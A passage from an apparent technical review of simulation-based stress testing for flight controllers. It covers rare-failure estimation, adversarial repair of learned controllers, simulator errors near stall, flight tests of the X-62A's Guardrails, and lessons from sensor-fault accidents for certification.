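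- one where the prediction is most uncertain
- one near the predicted boundary between passing and failing
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, with likely inputs favoured

The first two choices also favour likely inputs at the start, but this preference fades as the search goes on. Once the runs are finished, the fitted model replaces the simulator. For a problem with two inputs, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over them and calculates

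P̂ = Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

where p is the operational likelihood of a point and g is 1 if the model predicts a failure there and 0 if it doesn't.

The aviation test used a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, intended for automatic landing. The two inputs were the angle of the approach, centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator rendered the images, and the network failed if it missed the runway. It failed on 571 of 999 images, compared with about six expected from random sampling. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, and the estimate settled after just over 400 images.

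The true probability for the runway detector is unknown, but on three mathematical test problems the method's error was below 1 percent after 999 runs. Another experiment confirmed that the method needs to explore. On a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, its error was 3.6 percent, compared with 94 percent when it only refined the boundaries of failures it had already found.

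A failure with probability 0.0058 isn't very rare, and 17,000 random images would have been enough to measure that probability to within 10 percent. The method is worth using when each run is slow or expensive. The figure is the chance of failure on a single image, not the chance of a failed landing. A camera takes many images during one approach, and if the network misses the runway in one, it may well miss it in the next.

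The method is suited to problems with few inputs. A grid with 500 values for each of three inputs would have 125 million points, so a grid covering the 1,200 sensor errors in the F-16 tests would be far too large to compute. The method could still be a good way to map which combinations of altitude and dive angle the F-16 can't recover from.

### Ruling out failures that the sampler missed

Testers can protect an estimate against missed failures by drawing some of the flights from the ordinary disturbance model. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a fraction α of their samples from a learned distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. The choice applies to the whole sample and not to each step, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is then below

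P̂ + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α))

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes, with safe runs counting as zero.

In a car-braking test with a failure probability of 0.00845, this bound approached the true value much faster than the bound from plain sampling. In a quadrotor test, the learned distribution missed some failures, and the benefit was small. After a million simulations, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137.

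For very rare failures, the last term makes up most of the bound. At 95 percent confidence, that term is at least 8.6/N, nearly three times the 3/N bound that plain sampling gives when no flight crashes. Using this bound to show that a probability is below 10⁻⁹ would therefore take more than 8.6 billion flights, however good the learned distribution was.

A sharper formula might lower that number, but not by much. If the learned sampler never reaches the region containing a failure mode, only the ordinary random flights can put an upper bound on that mode's probability, and ruling out a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion of them. A tester can avoid running that many only by assuming something about where the failures are. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, says more generally that these methods provide no guarantees because they don't necessarily cover every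 scenario.

Lipkis and Agogino suggest that it may help to also calculate an upper bound from plain sampling, even if the sampling produces no failures. For their landing aircraft, ten million ordinary runs without a failure would give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷, about a million times their estimate. They knew the right answer from the formula, but for a real flight controller, the only reason to believe the probability was anywhere near the lower figure would be the assumption that the adversary had found every important way to fail.

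### What limits the estimate when simulation is cheap

The three billion F-16 flights would take 3.9 years on one core but about 34 hours on 1,000 cores. With a simulator this fast, a tester can run all the flights needed for the bound, which covers every failure mode in the simulation. Importance sampling is still useful for slower simulators and for collecting crashes to study.

Simulations that need little compute would also allow better tests of importance sampling. Most published tests cover probabilities that are easy to check, such as those between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025). Simulating ten billion F-16 flights would take about five days on 1,000 cores. If the crash probability were 10⁻⁹, those flights would produce around ten crashes, enough to expose an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

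When runs take this little compute, the accuracy of the estimate depends more on the disturbance model than on the number of runs. In the NASA landing problem, making the gusts 10 percent stronger raises the true failure probability from 4.0 × 10⁻¹³ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹², a factor of 11. If one gust lasts for the whole approach, instead of a new one arriving at each step, the probability rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or four billion times the original. Both changes are much larger than the estimate's own error of 19 percent.

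Moss and colleagues likewise say that their runway estimate depends largely on the assumed approach angles and distances, and recommend learning these from flight data. This is difficult when failures are rare. In the landing problem, the most likely way to miss the runway begins 5.3 standard deviations off the centreline, and only about one approach in seven million starts that far out. An operator would need records of tens of millions of approaches to check the model's accuracy at that distance.

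## Using found failures to repair the controller

Designers can use the failures found in simulation to fix the controller by hand, as the designers of the electric aircraft did after Braun and colleagues' adversary exposed a missing coupling term. If the controller is a neural network with hundreds or thousands of weights, an algorithm can adjust the weights instead. Either way, designers have to search for failures again, because the change may have created new ones.

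### Why old failures go out of date

A repair can remove one kind of crash and introduce another. For example, roll-angle errors cause the F-16 to pull up late. A designer could fix this by letting the pull-up begin while the aircraft is still banked, and replaying the old roll errors might then cause no crashes. But at 60 degrees of bank, a 5 g pull supplies only 2.5 g of upward lift. In the 30-degree dive from 600 feet, an aircraft that stayed at that bank would need about 800 feet to level out, instead of 300, so it would hit the ground.

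Old failures are still worth keeping because replaying them shows whether a later change reintroduces one. Passing them is poor evidence that the new controller is safe, since the search chose them for the old controller's weaknesses. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, call such failures "stale" and warn that a designer who has repaired all of them can become overconfident.

### Repairing the F-16 controller

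In their 2023 study, Dawson and Fan alternated between finding failures and changing the design. They kept the benchmark's original controller and added a neural network that acts only below a certain altitude. The network's weights and the altitude threshold together make up about 1,800 adjustable parameters. Five starting conditions were uncertain, each with a Gaussian distribution:

| Starting condition | Mean | Standard deviation |
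|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1,500 feet | 200 feet |
| Roll | 0 | 22.5 degrees |
| Pitch | 36 degrees nose-down | 22.5 degrees |
| Roll rate | 0 | 22.5 degrees per second |
| Pitch rate | 0 | 22.5 degrees per second |

Let x be the design, y the starting conditions and J(x, y) the cost of the resulting flight, where 15 or more means a crash. The method samples failures and designs with probabilities proportional to

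failures: p(y) · e^(J(x, y))

designs: p(x) · e^(−average of J over the current failures)

The factor p(y) keeps the failures plausible. A crash with a cost of 15 has its start's probability multiplied by e^15, or about 3.3 million. It therefore outweighs a zero-cost flight from the average start, unless its own start is more than about 5.5 standard deviations from the average.

The algorithm works as follows:

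1. Draw ten designs and ten sets of starting conditions at random.
2. Change each design in small random steps, favouring changes that lower its average cost on the current ten failures.
3. Pick the design that does best, and change each of the ten failures in the same way, favouring starts that are likely and that hurt this design.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 rounds, then return the best design and the latest failures.

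Dawson and Fan ran two versions of this method. One proposed purely random changes, while the other also used gradients and so needed a differentiable simulator. The random part of each step helps both versions escape local peaks.

Dawson and Fan compared the method with two baselines. Domain randomisation trains the design on randomly drawn starts. Adversarial gradient descent alternates between improving the design and making the failures worse, but without the method's random steps. Each method had the same number of samples. They then flew each finished design from 100,000 new random starts to see whether any flight was worse than the failures the method had predicted.

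They conclude that only their own method, with or without gradients, accurately predicted the worst performance of the finished design. The F-16 evidence for this is thin, because they plot the costs without stating how many of the 100,000 dives ended in a crash, and their examples of baselines that falsely reported success are a drone formation and a power grid. It is therefore unclear how much their method improved on either baseline for the F-16.

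The case for gradients is also weaker on the F-16. Dawson and Fan say that gradients clearly sped up the robot-search and power-grid problems, but they don't list the F-16 among those that benefited. Calculating gradients typically made each run take two to three times as long. Gradients may help less on the F-16 because the network switches on abruptly at its altitude threshold, and gradients carry little information about such jumps.

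Some of the dives may also have been impossible to repair. At the benchmark's usual speed, a 5 g recovery from 72 degrees takes about 1,450 feet, which leaves an aircraft that starts at 1,500 feet only 50 feet to spare. About one start in 18 is at least that steep. A 9 g pull would need only about 750 feet, which strongly favors repairs that make the network pull harder. Because the cost function doesn't include load factor, a repair that overloads the airframe could look like a success.

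### Training against an adversary that changes the aircraft

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a controller and an adversary together. The controller had to fly a simulated 4.9-kilogram drone with a 2.1-metre wingspan along roughly figure-eight paths in strong wind and turbulence.

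Every 0.04 seconds, the adversary adjusted the aircraft's six force and moment coefficients. Flight data set the limits on how large these adjustments could be and how fast they could change. The controller earned rewards for staying on the path and using its control surfaces smoothly, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's. In each round, the controller trained for about 11 minutes of simulated flight while the adversary stayed fixed, and then they swapped roles.

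For comparison, the researchers trained other controllers on random coefficient errors with the same limits. They trained four controllers each way and flew each one 1,000 times. In these tests, the coefficient errors came from an adversary trained against a separate, classically designed controller, so it had not learned the weaknesses of any controller in the table.

| Training | Average path error (metres) | Largest path error, averaged over flights (metres) | Control effort |
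|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 100 rounds | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random errors, 500 rounds | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversary, 100 rounds | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversary, 500 rounds | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

With 500 rounds, adversarial training reduced the largest error by about a quarter compared with either kind of random training. The four controllers trained this way each had a lower largest error than every other controller in the experiment, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. With 100 rounds, adversarial training gave the worst results. Marquis and colleagues think that these controllers had not finished learning, which is plausible because their opponent kept changing. A designer with little computing time may do better training with random errors.

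The researchers also trained one controller for 1,000 rounds and compared it with the classical design. With random coefficient errors, the trained controller's average path error was 2.29 metres, against 4.98 metres for the classical controller. The adversary raised both figures by about 20 percent. But under the adversary, the 1,000-round controller's largest error averaged 8.02 metres, higher than the 6.46 metres of the 500-round controllers.

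These results are about path-following and don't show that adversarial training prevents stalls. In the simulation, lift increases linearly with angle of attack, so the aircraft can't stall at any angle.

### Learned envelope protection against a classical design

A neural network can also learn the protection itself. In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues trained one to limit the angle of attack, load factor and pitch rate of a simulated F-16 by adding a correction to the pilot's pitch command. Each training flight lasted ten seconds, with a constant, randomly chosen pitch command and no roll command.

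They compared it with a classical protection that gradually reduces the pilot's command near the limits:

- In a hard, steady pull, both kept the aircraft inside its limits. The classical design followed the command better at first, and the learned one did better later.
- In a steady push, both kept within the limits, and the learned protection followed the command slightly better.
- In a roll combined with a pull that reversed into a push, the learned protection worked and the classical one failed.

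The last result is interesting because the network had never trained on roll commands. But it covers only one manoeuvre, and the researchers designed both protections, so a more carefully tuned classical design might have passed. In a wider set of runs that combined pitch and roll, the learned protection failed twice.

Catak and colleagues also used a lenient definition of failure, which counted an excursion only if it lasted at least two seconds. In one run with a steady push, they accepted a brief violation of the aircraft's negative limit. This would be a failure under the robustness measures described earlier, and overload can damage an airframe in less than two seconds.

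They tested pitch commands at fixed intervals, without an adversary. Running a search like that of Braun and colleagues on both designs would be a much harder test, and any failures found could be used in further training. Manufacturers have some interest in such systems. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes from a concept project for the Hurjet, a jet trainer made by Turkish Aerospace.

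### Overfitting to one adversary

A controller trained against an adversary may learn to defeat only that adversary. Fan (2023), in *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling*, gives an example from power grids, where a method plans generator output while an adversary looks for the most damaging power-line failures. The plan coped with the worst case the adversary found, but 17 percent of the failures in later tests were worse. When Fan and Dawson sampled many different failures instead, none of a million random trials exceeded the predicted worst case.

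Sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The F-16 repair used only ten failures at a time, and these didn't have to include every failure mode. Each round also replaces the previous failures, so a later repair could reintroduce an earlier flaw. Saving all past failures and replaying them after each change would guard against this with little extra work.

The 2023 formula also gives more weight to more severe failures, so a few extreme cases can outweigh the rest. In *RADIUM*, Dawson and colleagues made the weight almost stop growing once a flight counts as a failure, which gives mild but likely failures more influence. They tested the newer method on a model car that drives using a camera. The repair cut the failure rate from 4.4 to 0.6 percent in 1,000 simulated runs, and from five failures in 20 runs to one in 20 on the real car. The simulated improvement is convincing, while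 the result on the real car is encouraging but could be luck, since a repair that made no difference would still do at least this well about one time in 11.

A better check for overfitting is a held-out search, one that played no part in the repair. For example, a designer could repair the F-16 controller using failures from a diffusion sampler, then use adaptive stress testing to look for failures in the repaired controller. The two methods are unlikely to miss exactly the same failures. Random flights are also useful, but 100,000 of them without a crash would show only that the crash rate is probably below about three in 100,000.

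The drone experiment came close to a held-out search, since its test adversary had trained against another controller. But that adversary could use only the same six coefficients, within the same limits. It was also probably milder than an adversary trained from scratch against each finished controller, which would measure the remaining weaknesses more fairly. If the designer repairs the failures that a held-out search finds, that search becomes part of the training, and the next version needs a new one.

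### Worse ordinary flying and needless activations

Training a controller on rare failures can make it worse in ordinary conditions. Dawson and Fan noticed that domain randomisation sometimes produced designs with a lower average cost than their own, probably because it trained on easier cases. They suggest mixing sampled failures with ordinary random cases during repair. Marquis and colleagues compared adversarial training with random training only in flights where the adversary was active, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes a controller worse in ordinary flights.

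Another remedy is to keep the repaired controller close to the original. *RADIUM* does this by giving designs a lower probability the further they are from the starting one. The F-16 repair did not, and started by treating all parameter values in the allowed range as equally likely.

Two papers from November 2026 measure the side effects of repair more directly:

- *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports the fraction of states in which the repaired controller gives a different command, and the average size of the difference. One method in its comparison retrains the network on equal numbers of examples to correct and examples to preserve. It then calculates bounds on where the system could go over the next 50 time steps, and repeats the process until those bounds are safe.
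- *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with obstacles that appear after training. Its local repairs were on average 17.3 times as fast as full retraining in the cases where retraining worked, and retraining often ran out of time. After five new obstacles, performance had fallen by an average of 16.2 percent.

A loss of 16 percent might be acceptable for one repair, but a flight controller could go through many more than five.

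For ground collision avoidance, the most likely side effect of a repair is needless activation, because the easiest way to prevent more crashes is to start the recovery earlier. If a repair made Auto GCAS act with 1.6 seconds left instead of less than one, the system would withstand many more disturbances but would also interrupt flying that its test pilots considered safe.

The F-16 repair does not protect against this. A controller that took over at every opportunity could score very well, because the algorithm can raise the altitude at which the network takes over, the objective does not penalize intervening, and nearly all the test flights begin in a dive.

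Designers can reduce needless activations by accounting for them in both the repair and the test. Antonakis and Kraïem penalized every control input that their stall protection makes, to discourage interventions when there is no danger. Their single gentle test flight is very little evidence that this penalty is enough. A designer could replay thousands of recorded ordinary flights after each repair and reject any version that intervenes more often than the last. This takes little computing time compared with the search for failures.

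### When one tool both trains and tests the controller

If the same software finds the failures, repairs the controller and checks the result, one error can affect all three steps. For example, if the simulator overestimates lift at high angles of attack, the repaired controller will rely on that extra lift, and the test will show the aircraft recovering. Such an error is more dangerous in repair than in testing alone, because the repair algorithm searches for designs that benefit from it.

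A held-out search in the same simulator can't detect this, because even with a different algorithm it has the same lift error, disturbance model and definition of failure. Independence, which certification also values, therefore has to extend to these parts. A separate team could write its own failure measures, including stall and overload, and fly the repaired controller in a simulator that the repair algorithm never used. Agreement between the two simulators would still be weak evidence if both took their aerodynamic data from the same wind-tunnel tests, as most versions of the F-16 model do.

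A simple repair is also easier to check. A person can understand why a missing coupling term caused the failure and verify the correction by hand. Nobody can do that with 1,800 changed parameters, so the evidence for such a repair has to come almost entirely from further tests. Antonakis and Kraïem say that the lack of theoretical safety guarantees currently blocks industrial use of learned protections. Until that changes, designers may get the most practical use from these algorithms by studying what a successful repair does and building the same behaviour into a conventional controller.

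## Whether simulated failures would happen in flight

A simulated crash is evidence about the real aircraft only if the simulator gets the forces on the aircraft roughly right and the disturbance could occur in operation. Searching for failures makes the first condition harder to meet, because the algorithm looks for flights with low robustness, and an error in the simulator can lower robustness as easily as a flaw in the controller can.

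### Why a search finds simulator errors

Suppose real recoveries clear the ground by 300 feet on average, with a standard deviation of 60 feet. The simulator is fairly good, and its figure for any one flight is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 feet. Simulated clearances then have a standard deviation of

√(60² + 30²) ≈ 67 feet

If both spreads follow bell curves, a crash is 5 standard deviations from the average in reality but only 4.5 in the simulator. The simulated aircraft therefore crashes about 13 times as often as the real one, and only about one simulated crash in 20 would happen in flight. The simulator also misses more than a third of the crashes that would happen in flight.

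Those figures are for random flights. A learned search can do worse, because simulator errors usually follow a pattern that a learning algorithm can find. If a simulator exaggerates the nose-down force at one combination of angle of attack and sideslip, an adversary that reaches this combination is rewarded and learns to return to it. A failure sampler trained on the same flights will then produce hundreds of variations on the same error.

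Failures found in the F-16 benchmark might not happen in flight. The simulated forces change slope abruptly between entries in the look-up tables, and runs like those of Dawson and Fan can continue far beyond the stall.

### Why stall is the hardest case

Engineers can predict a wing's lift well at low angles of attack. In a stall, the air separates from the wing and breaks up into eddies, and the forces depend on where the separation begins and how far it spreads. *Three-dimensional variational data assimilation of separated flows using time-averaged experimental data* (2025) studies a wing section in deep stall and explains that strongly curved flow and changing pressure make separated flow difficult for existing turbulence models to predict.

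The forces also depend on what the aircraft has just been doing. A wing that pitches up quickly keeps its lift for a moment beyond the normal stall angle. Once it has stalled, the angle may have to fall well below that value before the airflow reattaches. The same angle of attack can therefore produce two quite different amounts of lift. The F-16 benchmark leaves out this effect, since none of its 16 variables tracks whether the airflow has separated. If the flow needs about ten wing-chords of travel to adjust, the adjustment takes 0.2 seconds for an F-16 flying at 540 feet per second. That delay matters little in a steady pull, but an adversary that changes the gusts 20 times a second can change them about four times before the flow adjusts.

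Flight data could correct the models, but there is little of it. Antonakis and Kraïem point out that experiments beyond the stall are often unsafe or infeasible, and that a model fitted to normal flight may extrapolate badly. Neural network predictions can also go wrong quickly outside the training data. A tester who replaced the simulator with a neural network and ignored the uncertainty in its predictions would probably find many crashes in conditions where those predictions were wrong.

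Published errors give some idea of how far simulated stalls can differ from measured ones. *Predicting the onset of airfoil stall in transitional and turbulent flows* (2026) compares simulated airflow over wing sections with measurements. In one case, a corrected version of a standard turbulence model predicted stall at an angle of attack about two degrees too low. Neither the standard nor the corrected version reproduced the sharp loss of lift after the stall, though the corrected one was much closer to the measurements above 15 degrees.

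The uncorrected model tends to predict too high a stall angle on these simple sections. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) reports that on high-lift wings, such as those with a flap added, the same standard model typically predicts too much separation and too low a stall angle. A tester therefore can't compensate by shifting every predicted stall angle by a fixed number of degrees.

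A two-degree error in the modeled stall angle can decide whether a simulated aircraft hits the ground. Suppose a wing stalls at 15 degrees in flight and can just deliver 5 g there. If the model stalls at 13 degrees, the pull is limited to about 4.3 g, and recovering from the 30-degree dive from 600 feet takes about 60 feet more. If the model stalls two degrees late, the simulated aircraft would recover from a dive that would end in a crash in flight.

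These are errors in computed airflow over wing sections. A manufacturer's flight simulator, which uses tables from wind tunnels and flight tests, should be more accurate near the stall. It is hard to say how much more accurate, because few comparisons with flight data beyond the stall seem to have been published.

Some simulated failures do not depend on this part of the model. The F-16 pulls up late because a roll error delays an ordinary manoeuvre, and simple geometry predicts most of the lost height. This failure is therefore more believable than a simulated spin, although its probability still depends on the assumed sensor errors.

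### Four checks on a simulated failure

The first check is to replay the failure in a more detailed simulator. Only failed flights need replaying, so this simulator can be slow. Replaying 1,000 crashes at ten minutes each takes a week on one processor core. If a crash does not recur, the tester should shift the disturbances slightly in time before dismissing the failure, because the aircraft may have reached its vulnerable moment a tenth of a second later than in the first simulator.

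Heidlauf and colleagues supply two aerodynamic models for the F-16, so a rough check is to see whether a crash happens with both. If it does, interpolation is probably not the cause, but an error in the wind-tunnel data that both models share could be.

The second check is to rerun each failure with many different errors in the aerodynamic coefficients and count how often the aircraft still crashes. The usual percentage errors are not enough for a stall, because multiplying the whole lift curve by 0.9 lowers the lift but leaves the stall at the same angle. The tester should also move the stall angle by a few degrees in each direction, and try a delay before the flow separates and before it reattaches.

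The next test runs the controller on the real flight computer, connected to a simulated aircraft. This can expose delays, rounding and differences between the controller's design and its final code. A failure that depends on a single computing step can appear or disappear in this test.

The last check is to fly the case at a safe altitude, treating some height far above the terrain as the ground. Software can add false sensor readings in flight while a safety pilot stands by to take over, but gusts are harder to produce. Altitude also changes the manoeuvre, because the air at 18,700 feet is about 56 percent as dense as at sea level. To get the same lift at the same angle of attack, the aircraft must fly 34 percent faster, and the same pull-out then takes about 80 percent more height. The tester must allow for this when judging whether the flight has reproduced a crash.

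Published searches have taken few of these steps:

- The F-16 studies by Delecki and colleagues, Kruse and colleagues, and Dawson and Fan stayed within simplified simulations and report none of the four.
- Braun and colleagues used a detailed simulation of the turboprop but kept its aerodynamic coefficients at their nominal values. They report no replay on a flight computer or in the air.
- Weiser and Kier varied the coefficients of their solar-powered aircraft as part of the search, in preparation for a first flight.
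- Lee and colleagues tested the compiled ACAS X prototype itself, which covers part of the third check, though for collisions between aircraft.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, tested a controller for the Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The controller learns in flight how to follow commanded pitch and roll rates. The researchers first used a genetic algorithm to search for the errors in inertia, balance, damping and control effectiveness that most disrupted the controller, with most errors limited to 5 or 10 percent. They then retuned the controller on the worst case and ran its compiled code with a simulated aircraft. They had also planned to test the code on real-time hardware but skipped this step because they didn't have a suitable aircraft model ready.

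Seven of the 36 flight trials failed, including four of the first eight. In two of those four, the controller's learned model of the aircraft had inverted parameters. The last two failures occurred in the only trials where the flaps moved to 40 degrees and back while the controller was learning. The aircraft's simulation already showed irregular forces at large flap angles because of flow separation. Konatala and colleagues don't attribute these two failures to those forces, but it would be sensible to check for a connection.

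These flights tested the controller in general without recreating the worst case from the genetic algorithm, so they give little evidence of whether that case was realistic. There seems to be no published example of a learned adversary finding a flight-control failure that a crew then reproduced in flight.

### Pilots attacking the limits of an X-62A

The closest flight tests used people as the adversary. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a protection called Guardrails on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test experimental control software. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

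command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

Here h is roughly the smallest margin the aircraft would have to any limit if it started the backup turn now, and β is a positive constant. The pilot has almost full control when h is large, and the backup takes over completely when h reaches zero. For load factor, the software simply clips the command.

The team flew 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The limits included a load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a floor of 18,700 feet, and a geofence (a virtual wall). Pilots pulled hard on the stick, dived towards the floor and rolled towards the geofence. In one ten-minute test, a pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude limits and the geofence, and Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes.

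The load factor did exceed its limits, by fractions of a g. This is a small violation, but it shows clearly how a simulator can hide a failure. The design model assumes that load factor N follows the command u according to

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

where τ is a time constant. With this equation, N always moves towards u and never passes it. If the software keeps every command at or below 4 g, the modelled aircraft can't exceed 4 g once it starts below that limit. An adversary could search the model forever and find no violation, yet the real aircraft overshot within a few flights. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the real actuators, which behave in a more complicated way than the equation.

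The flights also revealed some less desirable behaviour: the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding an angle-of-attack limit in future work to help prevent the rapid speed loss, which means the tests included no stall protection. The design model also assumed zero angle of attack and no wind.

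For learned searches, these tests mainly demonstrate a method. They show that a crew can safely attack an altitude protection if the "ground" is an imaginary floor above the real one. A team could use the same arrangement to fly a learned adversary's commands and compare them with a pilot's own attempts. But no algorithm chose the attacks in these tests, and nobody fed the software false sensor readings. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent.

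### Would a search have found real accidents?

A tester can also start from a real accident and check whether the disturbance model would have included its cause.

| Accident | False or missing data | Disturbance model that would include it |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, October 2008 | One source of angle-of-attack data jumped briefly to 50.6 degrees | Large spikes at random times |
| XL Airways 888T, November 2008 | Two angle-of-attack sensors froze in position | Stuck sensors with a shared cause |
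| Air France 447, June 2009 | Ice disrupted the airspeed measurements | Simultaneous airspeed errors, with a model of the crew's response |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | One angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high | A constant bias for the whole flight |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | One angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees | A sudden, lasting jump |

Independent Gaussian noise, the usual choice in the F-16 studies, could not realistically have produced any of these failures. With a standard deviation of one degree, an error of 21 degrees lowers the log-probability by about 220 at a single step and by about 44,000 if it lasts 200 steps. Much larger noise wouldn't solve the problem, because the sensor would then be almost useless on every flight.

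All five accidents began in ordinary flight, with the air still attached to the wings. Simulators are most accurate in these conditions, so better stall aerodynamics would not have helped a tester find the triggers. These accidents are well known partly because of their sensor faults, so they aren't a fair sample of all accidents, but a test of envelope protection should include accidents like them.

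*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas 72, explains how angle-of-attack spikes from one unit got past a system with three. If either of the two main readings strayed too far from the median of the three, the flight computer used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without comparing them. One short spike did no harm, but a second one at the end of the 1.2 seconds was accepted. The computer averaged the false reading of 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 and got about 26. Two automatic protections together then moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down.

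Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in its engineering simulator, using a false value of 26 degrees that lasted about 0.4 seconds. The simulator could therefore have revealed the flaw, but nobody had given it the right disturbance. According to the ATSB, design reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations all missed the problem, and the developers had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit.

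If the disturbance model had included spikes, even a simple search would probably have found the failure. If a tester divided each flight into half-second steps, as Braun and colleagues did, and gave each step a 50% chance of containing a spike, three steps would produce a spike, a normal step and another spike about one time in eight. That pattern is enough to cause the failure, because the second spike lasts from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds and covers the critical moment at 1.2 seconds. In over 128 million hours of actual use, however, the spike fault occurred only three times, and the aircraft pitched down on only one of those flights.

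The accident also supports testing on the real computers. According to the ATSB, each computer had two channels that read the sensors at slightly different times. During the pitch-down, the channels disagreed about the elevators, and control passed to another computer. A simulation with one idealised controller would leave out both the disagreement and the switch between computers.

**XL Airways 888T.** Seven weeks later, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a check flight at the end of a lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigator BEA, records that two angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving at about 32,000 feet for the rest of the flight. The crew later slowed the aircraft to check its stall protection. They lost control, and all seven people on board died. Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the final report,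 notes that the crew didn't know ice had blocked the sensors. Water had entered the sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft without shielding them.

A frozen angle-of-attack sensor is correct at first, because it keeps showing the angle at which it froze. The error grows only as the aircraft slows and its true angle of attack rises, so it is largest when stall protection most depends on a correct reading. Adding a constant bias would not reproduce this growing error, so the tester has to hold the reading fixed while the true angle changes.

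The shared cause matters just as much. If each sensor froze independently once in 100,000 flights, a given pair would freeze together once in ten billion. If one freeze in a hundred came from something that affected both, such as careless rinsing, they would freeze together once in ten million. Airbus had considered two similar false readings when it designed the A330 and A340, but the ATSB reports that Airbus judged a simultaneous failure of two units or related components "extremely improbable". The A320 is a different aircraft, but its accident shows that sensors do not always fail independently.

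Air France 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic after losing reliable airspeed data, killing all 228 people on board. The crew faced conflicting information, and the automatic angle-of-attack protection was no longer available. According to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, the aircraft stalled and the crew took no recovery action before impact.

A search that gives each airspeed sensor separate random errors would be unlikely to find this sequence. The search would have to include one event that disrupts several sensors together, the resulting change of control mode, and a pilot who keeps pulling the nose up. The pilot model would have to let one mistaken belief influence many commands in a row. Unless the tester ended the run at the stall, the simulator would also have to predict the aircraft's motion after it, where the simulator's aerodynamics are least reliable.

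Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. It used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. That sensor was badly calibrated on the Lion Air aircraft, and on the Ethiopian aircraft its reading jumped shortly after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

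A disturbance model with one large, lasting error would trigger MCAS almost immediately, so finding the activation would hardly require a learned search. Recognising it as a failure would be harder, because one activation lasted up to about ten seconds, while the Lion Air flight continued for around 11 minutes and the Ethiopian flight for six. In a 15-second simulation like those on the F-16 benchmark, the aircraft could still be well above the ground when the simulation ended. The test would have to run for minutes and include a crew who respond late or incompletely while several other alarms sound.

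## What stress testing can contribute to certification

A manufacturer that wants to use stress-test results in certification has to fit them to rules written for other kinds of evidence.

### What the rules require

Regulators of large civil aeroplanes in the US and Europe sort failures by their consequences and set a probability for each class, averaged per flight hour. They also expect more rigorous testing of software whose failure would do more harm:

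| Severity | Consequence | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | about 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement in the code |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | Also every outcome of every decision |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | about 10⁻⁹ | A | Also each condition's separate effect on its decision |

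In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is.

The probabilities apply mainly to parts that wear out or break. Software makes the same mistake every time it receives the same inputs, so engineers don't give it a failure rate. Instead, they follow DO-178C, a standard that calls for traceable requirements and thorough tests. A companion standard, ARP4754B, covers the development of whole aircraft and systems, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) recommends how to apply it. So if a design error in the control law causes crashes, a crash probability estimated by importance sampling has no obvious place in the usual calculation.

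The units differ too. Delecki and colleagues estimated a crash probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for one particular dive. Converting that to a rate per flight hour requires knowing how often pilots get into such a dive, which nobody has measured. If it happened once in 10,000 flight hours, the crash rate would be 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The single-fault rule suits a learned search better because it doesn't involve probabilities. A tester can let an adversary control the output of one angle-of-attack sensor, with errors of any size and timing that the sensor could physically produce. If the adversary causes a catastrophe, the design breaks the rule. A search like this might well have exposed the flaw behind the Qantas 72 upset.

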